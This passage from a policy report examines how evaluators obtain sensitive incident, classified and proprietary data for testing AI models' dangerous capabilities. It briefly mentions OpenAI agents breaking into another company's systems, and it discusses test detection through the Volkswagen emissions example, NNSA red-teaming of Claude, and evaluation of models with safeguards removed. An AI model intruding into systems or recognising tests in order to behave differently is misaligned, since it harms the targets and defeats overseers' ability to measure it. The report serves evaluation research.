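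More than four years later, these duties haven't taken effect, because they depend on a rule that CISA has to write. CISA proposed one in April 2024, estimating that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, but missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November.

Much of the resistance concerns cost. Companies asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and to align the rule with reports they already have to file. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader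 says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

If the rule takes effect, it should reduce one important bias, because victims will no longer be free to keep serious incidents quiet. It will do less about failed attacks, since an attempt blocked at the first step is rarely serious enough to report. Early reports will also lack detail, because companies often don't know after three days how the attacker got in.

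CIRCIA requires CISA to publish aggregated, anonymous findings every quarter and to give anonymous reports on attack campaigns to various groups, including security researchers. Their usefulness to evaluators will depend on how detailed they are. A quarterly count of ransomware cases would add little, but a count of intrusions by the stage they reached would help evaluators calculate success rates.

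### Two research schemes that ended early

The Department of Homeland Security had earlier considered a scheme much closer to what evaluators need. In the early 2010s it held workshops with insurers, who lacked the data to set prices for cyber insurance. In 2015 a working group of insurers, company security chiefs and other experts proposed a repository to which companies would submit anonymous incident reports.

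The working group wanted 16 kinds of data, including the timeline, the attacker's apparent goals, the security measures that failed and how the company detected the attack. An evaluator could have built a realistic threat model from such records. The group also listed likely obstacles, such as doubts about anonymity, commercial disadvantage and whether everyone would contribute fairly.

The repository never opened. Its design gave companies a reason to wait, because each would have borne the cost and risk of its own reports immediately, while useful statistics would have appeared only after many others had joined. Insurers would have gained the most, but the systems that had been attacked belonged to other companies.

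The department's other scheme, IMPACT, did operate for years. It grew out of an earlier programme called PREDICT and gave approved researchers access to cybersecurity datasets. A central website listed the datasets and handled requests, while many of the universities and companies that supplied the data kept it on their own machines. Researchers had to accept conditions on how they used the more sensitive datasets.

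IMPACT was unusual because it was for researchers from the start, so an AI evaluator might well have qualified for access. But it mostly offered measurements of internet traffic, including traffic from attacks, and few accounts of what attackers did inside a company. This made the data easier to share but less useful for testing an AI model on a long attack.

The department has since closed IMPACT. Some suppliers, such as the internet research centre CAIDA at the University of California San Diego, still share data directly. Researchers can still get some of the datasets, but they have lost the central catalogue and the common application process. A scheme that serves researchers depends on continued funding, because the companies that supply the data get little in return.

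### The developers' own agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members share: weaknesses in their models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as signs of a particular attacker; and "capabilities of concern", which include skills relevant to biological weapons, hacking and models acting on their own.

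The last category could directly improve dangerous-capability tests. If one company finds that its model can help with a difficult laboratory step, the others can check their own models for the same skill. Each company quickly gets useful information in return because they all face similar attackers. They can share the finding without publishing it, which limits the information hazard.

The agreement is still active. In June 2026 Meserole, who heads the Forum, told Congress that all six members had joined it. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of building new ones, and favouring "signal rather than volume". The first recommendation suits the Forum, which runs one of those channels, but the slow progress of the government schemes also supports it.

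Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works because the exchanges are private. Independent evaluators aren't members, although a government evaluator may hear some of the same information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026) says a developer may choose to brief an agency about a new capability, a threat model or early results from its own testing. These briefings can be informal, so what a government learns depends on what each company decides to mention.

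Antitrust law remains a concern because the members compete with each other. The 2015 Act's exemption helps when they discuss cyber threats but probably doesn't cover discussions of a model's biological skills. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under both antitrust and export control law.

### Gold Eagle

The newest US scheme deals with software flaws instead of incidents. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating classified tests of AI models and directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating from the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Homeland Security Department and CISA.

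The Gold Eagle clearinghouse exists because AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort through them. In August, CISA released a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Valid reports then go into VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate fixes with software makers. The aim is to get the most urgent fixes to agencies and infrastructure operators first, but the clearinghouse mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

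Companies have a practical reason to take part, because a warning about a flaw in their own systems is immediately useful. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that opponents in a lawsuit might subpoena the data, and advises participants to check that the 2015 Act protects what they share. If Congress lets the Act lapse again, that protection becomes doubtful, although contracts between the government and participants could replace some of it.

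In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, says companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet. Barney cites SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian spies used to get into many organisations. US regulators sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over statements to investors, and dropped the case two years later. Security chiefs at other companies might reasonably conclude that they are safer putting less in writing.

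It is too early to say whether Gold Eagle works. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle also provides no information on how real attacks unfolded, because companies still report active incidents through other channels.

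The unfixed flaws that Gold Eagle handles would be awkward to use as test questions, even before the fixes come out, because AI models found many of them. If a developer's own model found a flaw, the developer already knows the answer.

### Why companies hold back

Liability is the obstacle that companies mention most, but removing it wouldn't be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a useful incident record takes $20,000 of staff and legal time and carries a 1% chance of a $5 million lawsuit. The expected cost is:

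$20,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $70,000

Complete legal protection would remove $50,000 of this cost. The company would still pay $20,000, and perhaps suffer bad publicity, for a better AI test that benefits everyone else as much as it benefits the company. This fits what happened under the 2015 Act, when automated sharing collapsed even though companies had legal protection.

Reporting an incident is harder to justify when the company gets nothing back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority. A company that is legally required to report will still do so, but it has no reason to add failed attempts and other details that the form doesn't ask for.

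Even when companies do share, the rules usually favour people who defend networks over people who test AI models.

| Scheme | Who receives the material | An outside evaluator's way in |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Federal agencies and other companies | Persuade a company that the test serves cybersecurity |
| CIRCIA | CISA and other agencies | Anonymous summaries, once the rule takes effect |
| IMPACT | Approved researchers | By application, until it closed |
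| Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Only through a member or a government |
| Gold Eagle | Agencies, software makers and operators | No stated role |

The schemes that have lasted tend to require less of participants and benefit them sooner. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance have to contribute intelligence, so nobody can join only to read what others provide. The Forum's agreement covers six companies with similar problems. Gold Eagle relies on a platform that software makers already knew. All three mainly share warnings that recipients can act on, which keeps reports short.

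Short warnings are much less useful for testing AI models than for defending against attacks. A defender who receives a malicious address can block it without knowing anything else about the attack. An evaluator needs the order of the steps, the failed attempts and the number of tries, which companies tend to leave out because defenders don't need them.

Aviation has a reporting scheme that serves both groups. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a searchable database. NASA doesn't regulate aviation, and people who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The reports include mistakes that caused no accident, so researchers can study those as well as accidents. Attackers, unlike pilots, won't report their own failed attempts, so a similar scheme for cyberattacks would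 have to rely on what defenders and AI developers observe.

Evaluators could also ask for totals instead of full records. They need only four to calculate all three success rates in the ransomware example: 1,000 attempts, 500 break-ins, 100 stolen administrator accounts and 80 successful attacks. An incident-response firm or an AI developer could publish figures like these for a year's cases without naming a victim or explaining how any attack worked.

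## Classified data and government-run tests

Governments hold some of the most useful data for testing AI models, including results from weapons programmes, intelligence about attackers, and software flaws that agencies keep secret. No contract or liability shield would give an ordinary evaluator access to this data.

### What only governments have

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Only a few governments have built and tested them, so nobody else has records of which designs failed. US law also treats weapon design information as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen working from public physics. An outside evaluator who wrote an accurate answer key could be creating a classified document. Courts have never settled how far this rule reaches, because the government dropped its best-known case, against The Progressive magazine in 1979,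 before an appeals court ruled. Few universities would want to take that legal risk. In a press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic said the sensitivity of nuclear information makes nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

Governments also have records of old biological and chemical weapons programmes. The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969. Its records could replace some expert guesswork about which production steps are hardest, although the methods are decades old.

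Intelligence agencies sometimes see an attacker's planning, tools and failed attempts, which victims mostly miss. This information could help evaluators estimate how often each step of an attack succeeds. But releasing it might reveal how the agencies watch attackers, who would then change their methods.

Agencies also find software flaws and decide, case by case, whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. The United States published its rules for these decisions in 2017, but not a list of the flaws it keeps. The damaging WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 both used EternalBlue, an exploit that Microsoft said had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). After those attacks, the NSA is unlikely to send working exploits to an AI company as test questions.

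### Who can build a classified test

A US evaluator needs a security clearance to see classified data, and a job that requires access to it. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the clearance application. Clearances normally go only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers, and the background check can take months. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear weapons data, so a hacking expert with a clearance from another agency can't automatically start writing test questions about nuclear weapons.

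The work also has to happen in a secure facility on approved computers, so if the prompts contain secrets, the developer must let its model run there. Anthropic did this in 2024 for tests of whether Claude would share sensitive nuclear information, and believed Claude was the first frontier model used in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

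Most of the people who can build classified tests already work for an agency, a national laboratory or a defence contractor. Knowing how weapons work doesn't make them good at testing AI, and the people who are good at it usually lack clearances. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a set of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien warns that hiring and clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy". The institute wants a reserve of experts who already have clearances and can join in an emergency. That would help with staffing, but the government would still choose who was in the reserve.

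### A nuclear filter built without the secrets

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, partly got around this barrier. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give dangerous answers. They later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

After a year of this work, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than, say, power stations or medicine. It could give Anthropic this list without revealing the classified knowledge behind it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

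Anthropic also had confidential data to protect, because real test conversations would have come from its users. It generated more than 300 artificial prompts instead, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* puts its overall accuracy at 96.2%. These figures also indicate what was in the test. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, the harmful share of the prompts was:

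(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones. Avoiding false alarms on 81 prompts is only modest evidence. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result:

0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05

Harmful conversations are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 harmless conversations and about 95 harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations, and the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early results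 suggest it works well.

If the NNSA left a warning sign off the list because the sign itself was too sensitive, the classifier would not screen for it, and testing with more prompts based on the list would not reveal the omission. Only someone with a clearance could find it, by comparing the list with the classified knowledge.

The classifier is also a safeguard that detects when a user is asking about weapons, whether or not Claude could give a useful answer. The NNSA's red-teaming addressed whether Claude could, but the public received only the classifier's scores, not the red-teamers' findings. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The method could work for other secret subjects where officials can describe the warning signs without revealing the secret.

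### CAISI and the agencies behind it

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets models through agreements with developers. It has no weapons programme or intelligence officers of its own, but it has partners in other agencies that hold the classified data.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

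Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which keeps refusals from lowering the scores. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The 40 evaluations are evidence of good access to models, but NIST did not say how many used classified material, so the total is not evidence of access to classified data.

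The other agencies work with CAISI through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2024. The founding members included the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

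Each member is supposed to contribute expertise, equipment and staff time to shared tests and red-teaming. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, infrastructure and conventional military uses. This arrangement lets developers negotiate with one civilian office instead of ten security agencies. It also lets an agency test a model against its own secrets without giving them to CAISI. But CAISI cannot order an agency to take part, and a busy agency may put its own work first.

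Some of CAISI's work does not need to be secret. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of models' chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI stands for CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which also appears in an October announcement by NSA (2026).

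### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, CAISI was the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. But on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made three departments responsible for creating a classified way of measuring models' hacking skills within 60 days. The three are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

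The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The agencies build the classified benchmark and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
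3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping the operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using this section to create a licence or permit for new models. It also set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle.

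*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is longer than many outside evaluators get, but it has to cover both testing the model and using it to strengthen the government's defences. A classified test may also need secure computers and cleared staff before it can start.

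The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model unless it was also good enough at hacking. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to consider biological, chemical and nuclear skills as well, along with the ability to automate AI research. They also noted that the order appears to give independent evaluators no role, and doubted that government staff could keep up with new models on their own.

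### The framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it.

The order requires the benchmark and threshold to be classified, but not the framework that explains how companies take part. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

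| Part of the process | Public status |
|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, though developers may learn it |
| Rules for taking part | Unclassified but unpublished |
| How to qualify as a trusted partner | No published criteria |

Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from people briefed on them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules apply to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but don't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the models, which must stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them.

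Employees would also have limited access during those 30 days. Nolan (2026) interpreted this as including the developer's own staff in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. That would be a significant change, because developers often use new models internally before release, and the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer included an unreleased model.

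Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Testing at this stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves little time to fix problems and misses models that a company never plans to release. CAISI and AISI have sometimes started earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at several stages of development.

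The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download. This leaves out the strongest Chinese models, although CAISI can still test those after release, as it did with Kimi K3. Nolan reports that some smaller US developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Attempts to make the rules public have achieved little. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and then sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether US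 companies could share covered models with foreign governments. That question matters to AISI, which relies on early access to American models.

### Evidence of how the government uses its power

The government intervened in releases before it finished the framework. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions make the programme voluntary "in name only", since other developers have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

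The export controls are also the best-documented example of a decision with no published test to support it. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government then justified the controls with only verbal evidence and no report of an evaluation by experts. Officials may have had good classified reasons, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

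The NSA's role has grown since then. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. The article does not name these models or explain the decisions, so it is unclear whether the classified benchmark played any part.

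VandeHei also describes a case in which the NSA's secret knowledge was probably essential. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

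To judge how serious such a discovery is, an evaluator has to compare it with the best existing attacks. Some of those are probably secret, and the NSA is the US agency most likely to know them. But the government's knowledge was useful in this case only because the developers chose to give a warning, and VandeHei does not credit any government test with detecting the new ability.

VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency that can red-team the best models. That claim seems too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations and the national laboratories' work on industrial systems. The NSA's advantage is clearer in code-breaking and advanced hacking, where its staff have tools that other evaluators lack.

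### The dispute over secret benchmarks

Keeping a test secret has advantages. Agencies can use flaws and attack methods that they would never publish, so the tasks can more closely resemble what a skilled state attacker does. Developers are also unlikely to have trained their models on the questions. Publishing a detailed test of offensive hacking could help attackers measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

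A civilian agency can prevent contamination by withholding its test data without classifying it, as NIST does in the programme described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Classification doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy. The NSA's benchmark could become outdated as quickly as AISI's private Zero Energy range did, and outsiders wouldn't know because they would have no scores to check.

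Classification also prevents outsiders from finding ordinary mistakes. Anthropic had published the numbers for one of its biological thresholds, so Epoch AI's reviewers could see that it was impossible to reach. Someone inside the government would have to spot a similar mistake in a classified test. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The order supports part of this argument, because it does not classify the framework.

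The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Three departments share responsibility for the benchmark and several officials must be consulted, but all of them work for the same president, and none has to publish a disagreement. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a rival system, wants the job done by a civilian agency whose decisions people can see and question.

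The federation instead proposes an independent check that would keep the secrets within the government and organisations it already works with. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres work mainly for the government but are not part of it. They include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the agencies concerned. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

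This proposal is practical because it avoids the long wait for new clearances. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might be reluctant to embarrass an important customer. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days, unless the centres checked the benchmark in advance instead of checking every result. The public would still have to trust the centres, though a second technical opinion would make an unnoticed mistake less likely.

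### British security agencies and AISI

AISI works closely with security agencies too, but a civilian department runs it. The director of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, sat on the advisory board of AISI's predecessor in 2023. AISI has since worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

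The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, advised AISI on its harder simulated networks. Its experts can say which defences are realistic without revealing an exploit or naming a target, much as the NNSA could list warning signs without explaining how a bomb works. AISI could then publish how GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, and outsiders could discuss the test's weaknesses.

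## Ways to test a model without handing over the data

The National Cyber Security Centre gave AISI only advice, so its secret files were never exposed to a model. A utility, drug company or security firm often can't help that way, because the test requires its records. The data and the model then have to be on the same computer, and the data owner and the model owner each have reasons not to trust the other's.

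### The mutual-privacy problem

Most outside evaluators test closed models by sending questions to the developer's servers, which exposes the questions. If the developer instead sent the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the questions would stay private but the model would be at risk. One side has always had to accept one of these risks, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with data its owners can't share.

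Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual-privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

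P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first overlap is over model access. Evaluators want the deeper kinds, including the probabilities behind a model's answers, and developers guard them. The second is over the test questions. A developer doesn't need to read them, but it wants assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits and handling their access securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluators work, which reveals the questions.

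Knowing the method can be enough to spoil a test. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

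Keeping test methods secret from a developer can also make the tests less effective. After an outside group, now called METR, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped METR find more problems if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but think that evaluators could get most of that benefit from deeper access to the model. Domain data makes the choice harder because a third party may own it. An evaluator can decide to show a developer its own questions, but it can't make that decision about a utility's network plans.

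| Method | Where data and model meet | What comes out | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer's servers | Full answers | The developer |
| Neutral host | The host's test system | Scores | The host |
| Secure room | An isolated computer | Whatever passes inspection | The room's operator and the people inside |
| Hardware enclave | Encrypted memory on a chip | Results that both sides approved | The chip makers and, in part, the cloud company |
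| Scores only | Any of the above | Totals or warning signs | Whoever calculates them |

### Contracts that limit logging

Under a contract, the data still goes to the developer's servers, but the developer promises not to keep or misuse it. The terms of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, are a good example. Whoever runs the model must agree to use the private questions only for the requested test, keep nothing except short-lived operating logs, and not train on the material or have staff inspect it. If the operator can't give an adequate guarantee, the test shouldn't go ahead. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, but warns against weakening protection for whistleblowers.

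Some developers already sell a similar promise to businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes "zero data retention", under which the company keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. But such terms can change quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic considered the records essential for catching certain attacks and predicted that customers would dislike the rule (The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). It dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports.

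Questions that test for dangerous capabilities are harder to keep private because they look like misuse. The software company Axoflow reports that Anthropic can keep content for up to two years if it is flagged as breaking the usage policy. An evaluator with questions about pathogens would therefore want an explicit exemption from this retention rule as well as from ordinary logging.

The main weakness of a contract is that the evaluator can't check whether the developer is keeping it. Bucknall and colleagues did not know whether developers applied zero retention to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it if they did. Data can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Those benchmarks were public, so no developer had broken a contract, but the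 finding shows how easily test material gets into training data.

Contracts remain the most practical choice for moderately sensitive data. They work with the largest models and with long hacking tasks, and they need no new equipment.

### A neutral host: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In a sequestered test, a trusted organisation keeps the data and the model's developer never sees them. NIST (2026), which describes itself as a neutral third party, launched a programme of this kind in July, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE).

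A data provider contributes an original dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, the provider receives careful measurements of how well top models do the task, without having to run the test. A developer submits a model that works with NIST's interface and learns how it compares with other models on the same data. NIST then publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

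AITE's first three tests have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

| Field | What the task supports | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 |
| Genomics | Checking differences between human genomes | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 |

A willing data holder can offer tests large enough to measure a model's error rate precisely. With 10,000 independent trials, the standard error of an error rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000), or half a percentage point. SecureBio's virology test, which took dozens of experts to write, has 322 questions, so its standard error can be up to about 2.8 percentage points.

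A host could run a dangerous-capability test in much the same way, but NIST would have to change several things. AITE publishes its results, and a public ranking of models by their skill with pathogens would help attackers choose one. All three current tests give the model text and an image and take a text reply, but a hacking test needs a network the model can explore. Security may also be a problem for now. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not classified. But the programme's road map lists sufficient security for this kind of operational data as a long-term aim, so a cautious power company might wait.

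The arrangement also depends on where the model runs. If the host runs it, the developer has to give the host its weights. If the host sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them, so the test again relies on a contract. Bucknall and colleagues expect that developers may resist an intermediary because they would lose some control over the evaluation.

AITE was still very small in late 2026. Its evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* schedule, and its overview listed only an example model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but in the early phases it is choosing data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. This favours tidy image collections over controller programs from a waterworks.

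### A secure room

Testers can also put the model and the data together on a computer with no outside connection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean rooms" for isolated environments, physical or digital, where people analyse sensitive information. It also describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. A drug company could put records of its failed experiments in such a room without letting a rival's research managers read them.

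Someone has to own the room, however. If the developer owns it, the weights stay on the developer's premises, but its staff run the machines that hold the questions. If the data holder owns it, the developer has to send the weights there. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download them. For closed models, Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. They say evaluators who get such deep access tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as its employees. A government can provide a more neutral site, as one did when Anthropic ran Claude in a top secret environment.

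Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to any remote method because it gives the most control over sensitive material. But they don't consider it feasible between countries for now. Governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to set the rules. These objections are much weaker when the developer, evaluator and data holder are all in one country.

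Someone also has to check what leaves an isolated computer, because a model's full answer to a question about a plant could repeat half of the plant's drawings. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) discusses a related arrangement for training, in which people inside a controlled environment can use the data and people outside receive only the finished model. Inspectors have established procedures for checking tables of totals before release, and newer research extends these procedures to trained models. Free text is harder to check, and checking outputs doesn't stop the people in the room from remembering the data they saw.

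### Searching training data without reading it

An evaluator can also send a program into the protected environment instead of a person. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes its 2024 trial of this approach with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. The trial tested whether an outsider could find hazardous biology in a model's private training data without reading the data.

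EleutherAI acted as the developer and kept the dataset on its own machines. The evaluator received invented records with the same structure as the real ones and used them to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data and inspected the results. It then gave the evaluator a summary, but none of the documents.

The program searched more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages, for material on three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. AISI had supplied a private collection with plenty of material on the three agents, so OpenMined knew what the search should have found.

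| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

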